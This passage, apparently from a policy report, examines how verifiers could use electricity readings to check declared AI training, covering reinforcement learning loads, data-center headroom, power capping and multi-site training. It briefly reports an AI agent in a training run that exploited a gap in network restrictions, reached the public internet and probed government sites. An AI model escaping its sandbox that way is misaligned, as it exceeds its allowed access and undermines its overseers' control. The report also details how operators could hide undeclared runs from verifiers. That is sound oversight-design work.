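The formula at the start of this section covers only the reassigned chips. If their former users get no replacement capacity, the fleet's consumption rises by the 33 MW in the example. If the provider sends those users' requests to other machines it owns, those machines draw more power too. In the extreme case, idle accelerators take over the whole load and add 62 MW. The total increase is then 95 MW, the same as if the provider had trained on the idle chips instead.

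A busy server can handle extra requests with less additional power than an idle one. In Vercellino and colleagues' tests, a server's power draw leveled off near 2.8 kW at 25 requests a second, while its text output kept growing well beyond that rate. Moving users onto fewer machines would therefore add little to electricity use, but they would get slower answers.

Their simulation, which turned away requests that the site couldn't answer within about ten seconds, gives a sense of how quickly users would notice the loss of servers. At 60% average occupancy, it turned away about 3% of requests, all of them at busy times. At 80% occupancy, it turned away about 15%. If a provider removed a quarter of the servers at the 60% site and kept the same users, the load on each remaining server would rise by a third. Interpolating between the two results suggests that roughly a tenth of requests would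 then be turned away.

A provider short of capacity might also raise prices, limit how much each customer can use or stop accepting new customers. According to Osmonbekov (2026), in *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups as ‘unprecedented’ demand*, OpenAI suspended new subscriptions to its most expensive ChatGPT plan on September 10, 2026, a week after launching its Astra model, and had done something similar with a cheaper plan in November 2023. Both times the company blamed a surge in demand, which is plausible given the product launches. But a cut in supply would look the same from outside. A verifier can infer from rationing when chips were scarce, but still has to find out what the rest of the fleet was doing.

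Renting replacement capacity from another company avoids the shortage. It moves the electricity for the displaced users onto that company's meter, but it leaves contracts and invoices that an auditor can ask for. Osmonbekov notes that OpenAI buys computing from CoreWeave, a company that rents out accelerators, as well as from Microsoft. Such contracts are routine for a fast-growing business, so finding one gives an auditor little more than a lead to follow up.

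Some displaced work has no outside users. A large developer runs thousands of internal experiments, and if it postpones those to make room for a large training run, only its own researchers notice.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning combines training and inference, because the model writes a batch of trial answers, called rollouts, for scoring before each update. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) explains that writing these answers takes up so much of the work because each update changes the model, which then has to write new ones for the next round, whereas ordinary pre-training passes over a fixed collection of data.

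*RollPacker* (2025) reports that when a model with 14 billion parameters was trained on 32 H800s, generation took about 70% of the time in each step, updating the model took 21–23%, and scoring took most of the rest. *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) puts generation at 70–80% for typical jobs. The share grows with the length of the answers. In *History Rhymes* (2025), it was 84% for a coding model and 91% for a mathematics model when answers were limited to 16,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and more than 95% when the limit was 32,000 or higher.

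When answers are short, reinforcement learning can spend more time on training updates than on generation. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), an account of building two models for Cantonese, reports that in the first stage of reinforcement learning, generation took 23% of the larger model's time and training updates took 41%. In the second stage, which used long chains of reasoning, generation rose to 87%. Reinforcement learning used 1,697 GPU-hours in all, five times as many as the other training stages combined. The project started from models that others had already pre-trained, so this ratio would be much lower for a company that does its own pre-training.

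These timings are shares of time and include no power readings, but combined with the H100 measurements they allow a rough estimate of power use. Chips working on the same batch have to wait until the longest answer is finished. *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* reports that this waiting took up about half of GPU time in one of its traces. Suppose the chips generate text for a quarter of the time at 80% of full load, wait for half of it at the idle level of 12%, and spend the last quarter on updates at 85%. The average would be 47% of full load, or 61 MW for the 100,000 accelerators in the example, which is 17 MW less than they drew while serving users.

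That estimate is probably low, because a chip that is ready to resume may draw more power than an idle one. Developers also have a strong financial reason to eliminate the waiting. Without it, generation and updates would each take up half the time, and average power draw would be 82.5% of full load, close to that of a busy inference server. Either way, the site's total electricity use is a poor guide to whether its chips are serving customers or generating practice answers for a new model.

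The load differs more in timing than in level. A developer can run reinforcement learning through the night, so its load lacks the daily rise and fall of a public service. The load does cycle with each training step, but slowly. A typical step in the second stage of the Cantonese project took about 8 minutes for the smaller model and 15 for the larger, compared with about a second in pre-training.

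Reinforcement learning counts toward California's compute threshold, so a verifier can't exclude it as a kind of inference. Scher and Thiergart focused their proposals on pre-training but accepted that future agreements might also need to cover post-training and inference.

### Checking a pause

A verifier may also want to confirm that training has stopped, as when OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September 2026. On September 20, an AI agent in a training run found a gap in the company's network restrictions and reached the public internet. *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (IANS, 2026) quotes the company as saying that it stopped that run first. OpenAI later decided to pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any inference in which they used tools. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US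 government sites* (Condon, 2026) places the wider decision on or just after September 25. OpenAI's account, *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), dates the pause from September 20 to October 1.

Suppose the pause freed 100,000 accelerators like those in the example. If OpenAI left them idle, its consumption would fall by 95 MW. That is 5% of the 1.9 GW of computing capacity it reported for 2025, and its capacity in late 2026 was probably larger. If the chips served customers and drew 60% of their full-load power, consumption would fall by 33 MW, or 1.7%. If they were fully busy serving customers and drew 80%, it would fall by 6.5 MW, about 0.3%.

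OpenAI had a strong reason to keep the chips busy during the pause. Ten days before the first run stopped, it had been turning away $200-a-month subscribers for lack of capacity. It was still allowed to serve ordinary users during the pause, but it has not said publicly what the chips did.

Even if the chips went idle, most records would not clearly show it. Over 11 days, 95 MW comes to about 25,000 MWh, or 0.07% of Microsoft's electricity use for the year to June 2025, and OpenAI's computing is spread over several providers. A regulator with hourly readings from the right building would see a sharp drop. That would support OpenAI's statement, but a steady load would not contradict it, and a fault or maintenance shutdown could also cause a drop.

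An earlier pause was even narrower. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August 2026, OpenAI said it had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. Its largest planned run was still on hold, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI had shifted resources toward safety, which may mean staff as well as chips. If the smaller jobs used the accelerators reserved for the largest one, the building's electricity load could have stayed almost the same.

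Future pauses in training may be much shorter. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes new rules under which automated monitors must alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behavior. If staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they must halt the run immediately. A run halted in the morning and restarted that evening would barely change a monthly electricity bill, even if every chip sat idle in between.

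## Unused power capacity in existing data centers

An operator can also train on newly installed accelerators, possibly without asking the utility for more power. Most data centers draw less power than their electrical equipment can deliver, and engineers call the difference at any moment headroom. A run that fits within the headroom keeps the site below its power limits. Whether a verifier notices the run depends on whether it compares the meter reading with the site's capacity or with its past consumption.

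### From the grid connection to the rack

Electricity reaches a rack through a series of switchboards and panels, each with its own limit. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes this arrangement at a 150 MW Meta site with 83,000 NVIDIA GB200 accelerators. Transformers lower the voltage of grid power before it reaches the site's 60 main switchboards, each of which can carry about 3 MW. The main switchboards supply smaller switchboards, which supply panels with a limit of up to 197.5 kW, and the panels feed the racks.

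A data center's "power" can mean any of five figures. Contracted power is the most the utility has agreed to supply. Provisioned power is the most the site's electrical equipment and grid connection can deliver. Nameplate power is the sum of the maximum power ratings on the manufacturers' labels for all the machines. Peak and average power describe what the site actually draws.

Even for one rack, the power provisioned can be far below the maximum possible draw. A GB200 rack at Meta's site would draw 72.1 kW if every component ran at its maximum, but Meta provisioned 49.2 kW because the components rarely all peak together.

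The capacity developers request from a utility is an even less reliable guide to consumption. Texas Scorecard reports that the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, warned regulators in 2026 that many of the large projects utilities had submitted might arrive late, at a smaller scale or not at all.

### Why capacity goes unused

In 2007, Google engineers Fan, Weber and Barroso published *Power Provisioning for a Warehouse-sized Computer*, an early large-scale study of unused power capacity. They tracked groups of up to 15,000 servers for about six months. One reason they give is that operators rarely fill a new building at once, so a new site may have a lot of power and few machines.

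Some capacity is left over in pieces too small to use. A 2.5 kW circuit can feed four 520 W servers but not a fifth, which leaves 17% of its capacity idle. The same problem occurs on a larger scale at a Meta site, where the main switchboards have an average of 160 kW of planned headroom each, or nearly 10 MW in total. A pair of GB200 racks, with its cooling and network equipment, needs about 113 kW, so the average switchboard has room for only one more pair. The headroom is below 50 kW on 13% of the switchboards.

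Uneven demand leaves more capacity idle, because the servers in a large group rarely all peak at the same time. Some racks in Google's search cluster reached 98% of their servers' combined maximum power, but the whole cluster of about 5,000 servers never went above 93%. A complete data center, where some machines were under repair or belonged to services with few users, peaked at 72% and averaged 59.5%.

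Data centers also need to reserve power for cooling, and Meta's plan sets aside 300 kW of each 3 MW switchboard for it. Cooling demand rises in summer, when short peaks can exceed the planned amount, so some of the capacity that is unused in winter will be in use by July.

Operators also keep capacity free in case of failures. In the typical data center that Fan and colleagues describe, power reaches the racks by two independent routes, each with its own backup supply. If one route fails, the other needs enough spare capacity to carry the extra load.

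### Rated and measured server power

Manufacturers usually calculate a server's nameplate rating by adding up the maximum power draw of every component. In an example from Fan and colleagues, the components of a server of their time added up to 213 W, and losses in the power supply raised the rating to 251 W. The server drew 145 W, or 58% of the rating, on the most demanding benchmarks they ran.

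AI servers come closer to their power ratings. The eight-GPU H100 server mentioned earlier was rated at 10.2 kW and peaked at 8.4 kW during training. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (Latif, Newkirk and colleagues, 2024) reports a median of 7.9 kW for the same training run. In a stress test that loaded the GPUs, the processors and most of the memory at once, the server reached only 8.5 kW, 83% of its rating. These measurements come from a single server from one vendor, and fans, memory and processors differ between models.

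The laboratory had designed its racks around the servers' rated power. Each rack held five of these servers, with a combined rating of 51 kW, on a 70 kW supply, which left a 27% margin for redundancy. At their measured maximum, the five servers would draw about 42 kW. A sixth would bring the total to 51 kW, so the rack could take one more server and keep its full margin.

The same gap can mislead a verifier who estimates a site's expected load from a list of declared chips. In servers like this one, 100,000 H100s have a combined rating of 127.5 MW but would use 99 MW at the median training draw. If the verifier expected the rated figure, the operator could run another 3,600 servers, with nearly 29,000 accelerators, before the site's power use exceeded the estimate.

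### Oversubscription and power capping

Machines rarely all draw their rated power at once, so many operators practice oversubscription, installing more equipment than the provisioned power could run at full load. *nvPAX* (Sivan, Shabat and Shkolnisky, 2026) gives the example of data halls with a combined capacity of 12 MW on a 10 MW utility feed, which works as long as the halls together draw no more than 10 MW.

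When they do, the operator needs a way to reduce the load before a circuit breaker trips. Power capping does this by limiting the power or clock speed of the machines, so that they work more slowly but keep running. Patel, Choukse and colleagues (2023), in *POLCA*, designed a system at Microsoft Azure for servers that run language models. It controls a row of 40 servers in four steps:

1. A meter reports the row's total power every two seconds.
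2. If the total passes 80% of the row's limit, the system slows the GPUs doing low-priority work to 1,275 MHz, from a maximum of about 1,400.
3. If it passes 89%, the system slows those GPUs further, to 1,110 MHz. If that isn't enough, it also slows the high-priority ones slightly.
4. If it passes 100%, an emergency brake cuts every GPU to 288 MHz within about five seconds, which almost stops their work.

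The second threshold is 89% because an ordinary command to slow down could need 40 seconds to take effect, and the load on Azure's inference clusters could rise by 11–12% of capacity in that time. The brake has to act faster because the backup power supplies can carry a serious overload for only ten seconds. The system lifts each restriction once power falls five percentage points below its threshold.

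In a simulation based on six weeks of data from a real inference cluster, this control let Azure add 30% more servers without using the emergency brake. The cluster's power use had peaked at 79% of its provisioned power. With 30% more servers, the same pattern of demand would have raised that peak to about 103% without capping, so the system had to slow machines only near peak demand.

Meta's newer system, Dimmer, is for training clusters and lets them run closer to the limit. It reads the power of each switchboard or panel every second and averages the readings over seven seconds. When the average approaches 97% of the limit, Dimmer gradually lowers the power limits of the accelerators on that equipment. It takes account of which jobs they belong to, because sharply slowing a few of a job's accelerators would hold up the rest.

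Faster controls make the narrow margin possible. Meta's servers apply a new power limit in under a second, well within the roughly 45 seconds that a main switchboard can carry 20% more than its rating before it trips. *Phase-Decoupled, Model-Calibrated Power Control for Disaggregated LLM Serving* also reports a delay far below POLCA's 40 seconds on NVIDIA's B200 when software on the server itself sends the commands.

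A site with effective power capping stays within its capacity no matter how many machines the operator has installed. A verifier therefore learns little from readings that never exceed the limit about whether the site has more accelerators than the operator declared.

### How much headroom operators have found

Headroom depends mainly on whether a data center runs training or inference. The earlier figures of 3% for training and 21% for inference come from Patel, Choukse and colleagues (2024), *Characterizing Power Management Opportunities for LLMs in the Cloud*, the peer-reviewed version of *POLCA*. The text of the 2023 version gives about 10% for training, but its table implies 3%. *Lit Silicon* (2025) draws the same contrast between training and inference.

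| Site or cluster | Peak | Headroom |
|---|---|---|
| Google search, 2007 (Fan and colleagues) | 93% of servers' combined maximum | room for 7% more machines |
| Google webmail, 2007 | 86% | room for 16% more |
| Whole Google data center, 2007 | 72% | room for 39% more |
| Azure inference cluster, 2023 (Patel and colleagues) | 79% of provisioned power | 21% of provisioned power |
| Azure training cluster, 2023 | 97% | 3% |
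| Meta GB200 site, 2026 (Ardestani and colleagues) | not given | 5–10% (planned) |

These percentages are not fully comparable. Google's engineers compared the peak with the highest power its servers could actually draw. If they had used nameplate ratings, they would have found room for 80–130% more machines. Meta's figure comes from its plan for placing racks rather than from metered power.

Operators have been using more of this spare capacity. *A Theory of Probabilistic Power Provisioning for Data Centers* (2026) reports that one capping system let Google increase oversubscription by 9–25%, and that another raised the safe level of oversubscription in Azure's general cloud from about 6% to 12%. At its GB200 site, Meta planned for 2.7 MW of computing equipment on each main switchboard instead of its usual 2.5 MW, an 8% oversubscription. It also planned to limit each accelerator to 960 W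 instead of 1,200 W, so the site could power 86,000 accelerators instead of 74,000. Each would run slower, but together they would do more work.

A new campus built for AI training is therefore likely to have much less unused power capacity than an older data center that runs a mixture of services. In Vercellino and colleagues' simulation, though, a 10 MW site for small training jobs averaged only 5.9 MW with 80% of its servers in use. So even if an operator calls a site a training site, a verifier can't assume that it uses nearly all of its power capacity.

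### A 500 MW site that averages 350 MW

Suppose a site has 500 MW of contracted and provisioned power and draws 350 MW on average. The 150 MW difference is as much as the largest training runs of 2025 drew, but most of it may be unavailable to a steady new load.

| Step | Power left |
|---|---|
| Contracted and provisioned power | 500 MW |
| After average use of 350 MW | 150 MW |
| After a 50 MW reserve for failures | 100 MW |
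| At the busiest time, when the site draws 423 MW | 27 MW |

The size of the reserve is an assumption. The peak of 423 MW assumes that average power is 83% of the peak, as in Google's data center in 2007. On these figures, the operator could add 27 MW without affecting its other work, or up to 100 MW if it slowed or postponed some of that work at busy times. A larger run would use the reserve kept for failures, and a single fault could then cause an outage.

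The operator would also need the chips. Meta's site has about 1.8 kW of capacity for each GB200. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* assumes that 300 MW is enough for about 1,530 racks with 72 GB200s each, or 2.7 kW per GB200. A 100 MW run would therefore need roughly 37,000 to 55,000 GB200s. At Epoch AI's price of about $3 million per rack, they would cost between $1.5 billion and $2.3 billion. Unless the operator already has the chips, it would have to place an order that leaves invoices and delivery records.

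The power, space and cooling must also be in the same halls. Meta plans for 17.7 kW per H100 rack and 49.6 kW per GB200 rack, so circuits for the older racks might not support the new ones. Older buildings might still work, since Meta put its GB200s in a traditional air-cooled data center by placing two extra cooling racks beside each rack of accelerators. The new chips would also need a fast network between them. At Meta's site, this network takes 8–9% of the power.

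### Capacity or history as the baseline

A verifier who compares the example site's load with its contracted capacity would miss a 100 MW run, because the average load would rise from 350 to 450 MW, still 50 MW below the limit. An operator that used its whole reserve could add at most 150 MW on average without exceeding the contract. This margin is much smaller at a dedicated training cluster like Azure's, where 3% headroom on 150 MW would be only 4.5 MW.

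Comparing the site's load with its own history could also reveal the same run, which would raise the average load by 29% while it lasted. The increase would be clearer in weekly readings than in annual ones. If the site grew at 37% a year, Google's overall rate in 2025, it would add about 130 MW a year, or 2.5 MW a week. A sudden 100 MW increase would be 40 times the normal weekly growth. Averaged over a year, however, a 100-day run would add only 27 MW, which could easily pass for part of the 130 MW of growth.

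The load at a real site grows irregularly. Each of the five buildings at Meta's GB200 site has a capacity of about 30 MW, so opening three of them could raise the load by nearly as much as the concealed run would. A verifier would have to investigate both increases and ask which machines the operator had installed. A run that started gradually would be harder to distinguish from growth than one that started all at once.

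Forecasts of data center demand are of limited help to a verifier. Rosenberg, Goldberg and colleagues, who prepared a ten-year forecast of this demand for ERCOT, write that utilities and grid managers have had serious difficulty producing forecasts they can defend. Utilities and grid managers have meter data and customers' plans, which a foreign verifier may lack.

Past power readings also don't help if the undeclared run had already started when the verifier began taking them, because the baseline would include the run. A new site has no baseline. Cooling needs vary by season, so it makes sense to compare each month with the same month a year earlier, but at a fast-growing site the equipment may have changed completely since then.

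Replacing older equipment can increase a site's computing capacity while its recorded electricity use stays flat. Ardestani and colleagues estimate that a 150 MW site does 1.9 times as much training work with GB200s as with H100s. The load can also rise without new chips. After testing its accelerators, Meta raised their power limit from 960 W to 1,020 W, which could add 5 MW across 83,000 of them.

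A verifier with access to the site can partly address this by updating the baseline whenever the equipment changes. It would need a list of the machines added and removed, and measurements of the power each type draws under load. For example, if the operator declared 10,000 new GB200s at 1.8 kW each, the load should rise by up to 18 MW. A rise of 30 MW would leave at least 12 MW unexplained. Comparing the reading only with the 500 MW contract would not reveal this discrepancy.

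## Training one model across several data centers

A 100 MW run at a single 350 MW site would stand out against the site's past electricity use. Companies already divide large runs among several buildings, and sometimes among cities, because few places can supply enough power for the largest runs. Dividing a run means that each site's electricity use rises less, but the sites must exchange data throughout the run, and a verifier could look for that traffic too.

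### Why companies link their sites

Power is usually the constraint. Epoch AI reports in its study of decentralized training that US requests for grid connections of 200 MW or more take over 55 months to process. Utilities also hesitate to build transmission lines for one very large customer whose demand might disappear, so several smaller loads in different grid regions can be easier to arrange. Siman-Tov and Singh (2026) write in *Introducing Virgo Network, Google's scale-out AI data center fabric* that Google designed its newest network because training now needs more power and space than one data center has.

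Smaller companies also link data centers. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a provider that sells two data centers 83 km apart as a single GPU cluster. Because such links are normal, a verifier who finds a fast connection between two sites can conclude only that they could share a training run.

### Google's linked campuses

Google has confirmed that it trained several generations of its models across multiple data centers. Its technical report *Gemini* (2023) describes training Gemini Ultra, the largest of the first Gemini models, on TPUs in multiple data centers. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a run on several groups of 8,960 TPUs, also in multiple data centers. In a February 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean said that the company's largest runs used synchronized TPUs in multiple metropolitan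 areas.

None of these statements names the sites, so the locations come from outside analysts and reporters. *Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024), published by the research firm SemiAnalysis, identified two groups of campuses. In Iowa and Nebraska, three sites lie about 15 miles apart around Council Bluffs and Omaha, and a fourth is about 50 miles away in Lincoln. The analysts expected these four to form a gigawatt-scale training cluster by 2026. They expected three more campuses around Columbus, Ohio, to reach 1 GW by the end of 2025.

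The Information reported in early 2026 that Google had used fiber-optic cables to connect data centers in Ohio and several sites across Nebraska and Iowa, pooling hundreds of megawatts and probably gigawatts of power. It did not attribute this information to Google. A single training run across both regions is even less certain, because Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros raised it only as a possibility.

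The size of a campus doesn't show how much of it Google uses for training. According to Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026*, both groups of campuses also run ordinary cloud work. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the Omaha site has 237 MW of power for computing equipment, but lists Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, only as a speculative user.

A training run across "multiple data centers" may take place on a single campus. Epoch AI suspects that Google trained Gemini 2.5 in two to four buildings near each other, perhaps all in New Albany, near Columbus. It estimates that the run drew between 20 and 200 MW, most likely about 40 MW. If the buildings were on one campus, a meter for the whole campus would have recorded the run's entire power draw.

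Google Cloud now advertises a much larger network, which can join 134,000 of its newest TPUs in one data center and more than a million across several sites. These figures are the most the network can connect and don't show the size of any actual run.

### Microsoft's Fairwater sites

Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (November 2025) announced a direct link between the company's Fairwater AI data centers in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which share the same design. They are roughly 700 miles apart, according to GeekWire. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes a dedicated network with 120,000 miles of fiber, some new and some repurposed, and says the company spread out its sites because of the availability of land and power.

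Both accounts confirm the network and its purpose, but neither names a model that Microsoft or a customer trained across the two sites. Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, said "nobody's really run into that problem yet" about the need to train across regions, although Google had already described doing so. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told Dwarkesh Patel that the goal was to combine the sites' computing for a large training job, and that the company would also use the sites to generate data and serve users.

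The Wisconsin site did not officially open until June 2026, according to ServerNews' *Microsoft запустила свой самый мощный ИИ ЦОД Fairwater в Висконсине* (2026). Some months earlier, The Information cited a SemiAnalysis estimate that the site was already using more than 350 MW for AI work. A joint training run could have taken place by now, but Microsoft's announcements do not show that one has.

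### How sites share a run

The simplest way to divide a run is by its data. Each site keeps a full copy of the model, and every training step then has four stages:

1. Each site receives a share of the batch in proportion to its computing capacity. A campus with 75,000 GPUs would take about three-quarters as much data as one with 100,000.
2. The site works out how its share of the data would change each of the model's parameters.
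3. The sites exchange these proposed changes and average them.
4. Every site applies the same average, so all the copies stay identical, and the next step begins.

Chips within a site communicate far more than this. For Gemini Ultra, Google split the model itself among the chips in each large group of TPUs, called a superpod, and divided only the data between superpods. The links between sites therefore carry only the proposed changes, but they have to carry them at every step. The time this takes is roughly:

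exchange time = distance × 5 microseconds per km + (parameters × 16 bits) ÷ bandwidth

The first term is the time light takes to travel through the fiber. The second is the time it takes to send the data, at 16 bits per parameter.

Suppose a model has 2 trillion parameters, the size Epoch AI gives for Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth. The sites have to exchange 32 trillion bits, 16 for each parameter. That takes 32 milliseconds at one petabit (10^15 bits) per second. Scott Guthrie, who runs Microsoft's cloud business, gave that speed for the network joining neighboring Fairwater sites. On a business internet connection of 10 gigabits per second (Gbps), the exchange would take 53 minutes. The 700 miles between Wisconsin and Atlanta would add only about 6 milliseconds each way if the fiber ran straight.

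A slow exchange keeps every chip in the run waiting. If a step takes five seconds of computing and the exchange adds another second, the run lasts 20% longer and the chips sit idle for a sixth of the time. Developers reduce the idle time by starting to send results before the computing has finished.

Engineers differ on whether bandwidth or delay matters more. Dean told Patel that a delay of 50 milliseconds hardly matters when each training step of a large model takes seconds, and his colleague Noam Shazeer agreed that only bandwidth mattered. Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros expect delay to be the limit in the long run, because a company can add fiber for little money once it has dug the trench but can't shorten the distance. However, they put the round trip between the US coasts at about 43 milliseconds, which is below Dean's figure. A verifier therefore can't rule out a shared run just because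 two American sites are far apart. According to Epoch AI, NVIDIA has tested the same approach on a model with 340 billion parameters, using two data centers 1,000 km apart.

### Epoch AI's 10 GW study

Epoch AI worked out what a 10 GW training run would take without a single 10 GW site. It chose 23 gas-fired power plants in the eastern half of the United States, each with roughly 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity, and imagined a data center beside each plant and a 4,800 km ring of fiber connecting them. The plants represent available power in general, and Epoch AI doubts that these particular plants could supply that much.

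The sites would hold about 3.7 million GPUs. At 30% utilization, they could do 5 × 10^28 operations in 100 days, about 100 times the total for Grok 4. Epoch AI assumed a model with 72 trillion parameters, trained on 2,000 trillion tokens. Each step would process 1.1 billion tokens, roughly the batch size above which returns diminish sharply. Under these assumptions, the run would need 1.8 million steps, leaving 4.8 seconds for each.

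To keep the delay below 5%, the sites would have to finish each exchange in about a quarter of a second. Light would take 24 milliseconds to travel the 4,800 km. Sending the data would take another 190 milliseconds at 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable. The total is about 4.5% of a step, so the run would finish at most five days late.

Epoch AI priced the fiber and its installation at $290 million and the switches at $120 million. The combined $410 million is less than 1% of the $90 billion needed to build the data centers, and the racks of GPUs would cost another $150 billion.

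The batch size is a weak point in this estimate because Epoch AI extrapolated it from published research on much smaller training datasets. For comparison, DeepSeek's V3 model used batches of at most 63 million tokens. If the largest useful batch were half what Epoch AI assumed, each step would last 2.4 seconds and the same network would slow the run by about 9%. The estimate is cautious in assuming that none of the exchange overlaps with computing. It is also cautious in considering only pre-training, because Epoch AI expects much of the computing in such a run to go to reinforcement learning and synthetic data, which are easier to divide among data centers.

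Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single campuses while they can get enough power for them. A network between sites adds links that can fail, requires permits from several states and complicates the software. But these are inconveniences, and the network is cheap enough that a verifier can't count on cost to keep a run at one site.

### Training with less communication

Google DeepMind has developed a method called DiLoCo ("distributed low-communication") that works over much slower connections. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before sharing the accumulated changes. The copies diverge during those steps, and a second calculation then merges them.

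*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a version in which the sites no longer wait for one another. The engineers divide the model into 24 fragments and synchronize one at each step, so each fragment is up to 24 steps out of date. A central program collects that step's fragment from the groups of chips that are ready, after waiting briefly for slower groups. It merges the copies, giving more weight to groups that have processed more data, and sends the result back while the chips keep computing.

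*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports using this method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over connections of 2 to 5 Gbps. Training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronization because sending all 12 billion parameters at every step is slow. By the formula for exchange time, each exchange would take 38 to 96 seconds over such a connection.

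The other experiments used smaller models, with up to 9 billion parameters, or up to 3.8 billion active at a time in mixture-of-experts models. These models scored an average of 64.1% on benchmarks, close to the 64.4% for conventionally trained models. The largest claimed reduction in bandwidth, from 198 Gbps to 0.84 Gbps across eight data centers, comes from a simulation. The results for clusters of up to 2.4 million chips were also simulated, because the team used only about a thousand physical chips.

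These results are all far below frontier scale. One of the longer runs trained a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens. By the usual approximation of six operations per parameter per token, that took 3 × 10^22 operations, less than 1/3,000 of the 10^26 threshold. The team found that the method remained competitive with conventional training as models grew, and expects it to suit the largest runs best, but has not published results at that scale.

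Two other experiments are relevant to what a meter would record. In one, the team mixed two generations of TPUs in the same run without losing quality. In the other, the team added groups of chips for part of the run, going from 4 groups to as many as 16, to imitate machines that become free at night. Training took 38% less time with the same total computation. A verifier would normally look for steady power use at a fixed set of sites, and a run like that would not show this pattern.

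### What splitting does to a site's share

A 300 MW run takes 75% of the power at a site that averages 400 MW. If ten such sites share the run equally, it takes 30 MW, or 7.5% of the power, at each. The company's total power use does not change. The last column of the table uses Google's average of 5 GW in 2025.

| Sites sharing the run | Run's power at each site | Share of a 400 MW site | Share of a 5 GW fleet |
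|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 MW | 75% | 6% |
| 2 | 150 MW | 37.5% | 6% |
| 4 | 75 MW | 19% | 6% |
| 10 | 30 MW | 7.5% | 6% |

Spreading the run over more sites can lower its average share of their load only to 6%, its share of the company's total. A run spread over the whole fleet in proportion to each site's load would take 6% of every site. The average share is higher with fewer sites, but with ten it is already close to 6%.

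A 300 MW training run at a single site is hard to mistake for growth. A 400 MW site growing at Google's 2025 rate of 37% a year would add just under 3 MW a week, so the run would equal about two years of growth. Split evenly across ten such sites, it would equal about ten weeks of growth at each. Comparing a site's power use with its capacity would also be a poor way to detect the run, since each site's 30 MW share is only slightly more than the 27 MW that the 500 MW site considered earlier could spare at its busiest.

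The change is smaller still if the operator reassigns chips that were already serving users. If those chips go from 60% to 85% of full load, a 300 MW run raises the fleet's electricity use by about 88 MW. That is 1.8% of the fleet's 5 GW, or 2.2% of the load at each of ten sites.

Splitting a run across ten sites makes it harder to detect, but a verifier with readings from all ten can partly offset this by adding them up. Suppose the verifier can predict each site's load with a typical error of 20 MW. A 300 MW run at one site would be 15 times that error and easy to detect. If the run is split evenly, each site's share is 30 MW, only one and a half times the error and too little to act on. But if the errors at the ten sites are independent, they partly cancel in the sum. The typical error in the total is then 20 × √10, or about 63 MW, and the 300 MW run is nearly five times that.

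The errors would probably not be fully independent, because a product launch can raise demand at every site at once and a heat wave can raise cooling loads across a region. If all ten errors moved together, the error in the sum would be 200 MW and adding the readings would not help. A verifier would need to account for these common causes before relying on the total.

An authority trying to detect the run would also need electricity readings from every site. Sites in different regions may buy power from different utilities, each of which sees only its own share of the run. An authority that collected hourly data from four of the ten sites would see only 120 MW of the run's 300 MW. The provider's annual total covers all its sites, but it arrives late and averages the run over a year. Even a complete total for one provider would miss part of a run that the developer had split among several.

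### Signals between sites

Splitting a run across sites creates evidence that a run at one site would not. The sites exchange traffic, may stop and start together, and may raise and lower their power use at the same times. Published engineering accounts support the reasoning behind each signal, but those from Google and Microsoft describe how training systems behave and give no detection or false-alarm rates. The three signals are proposed ways to detect an undeclared run, and a verifier would have to measure their reliability.

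Traffic between the sites is the most direct sign of such a run. If the 2-trillion-parameter model exchanged its changes every five seconds, each site would send an average of 6.4 trillion bits per second for months. Siman-Tov and Singh published a measurement of training traffic inside a data center, with bursts that fill the link for less than a millisecond. A verifier with counters on the cables between sites could look for a regular exchange on a longer timescale. Heavy traffic alone would prove little, because Microsoft built its network to carry fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and synthetic data production as well as pre-training.

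Communicating less often would weaken this signal much further. If the saving in Google DeepMind's simulation held for a model of this size, average traffic would fall from 6.4 trillion to about 27 billion bits per second. Douillard notes that existing connections between data centers can carry the 2 to 5 billion bits per second used in the real test. A verifier who finds only a slow link between two sites can therefore rule out conventional training of a large model across them, but not a method like DiLoCo.

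Matching start and stop times would be weak evidence that sites were training one model if each site started and stopped only once, because two changes of load can coincide by chance. A long synchronous run would provide more evidence. *Gemini 2.5* reports hardware failures that interrupted training several times an hour. In a conventional synchronous run, a failure at one site holds up the others, so power should dip at all of them at nearly the same moment. At two interruptions an hour, a 100-day run would produce 4,800 of these shared dips, which would not be expected from unrelated jobs.

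The verifier would need fast meters to see these dips. Google DeepMind's simulations assume that a cluster takes tens of seconds to reorganize after a failure, and a dip that short would mostly disappear in a fifteen-minute average. Decoupled DiLoCo removes the shared dips, since its main purpose is to let the other groups continue when one fails. Groups can also join or leave partway through a run, so their start and end dates need not match.

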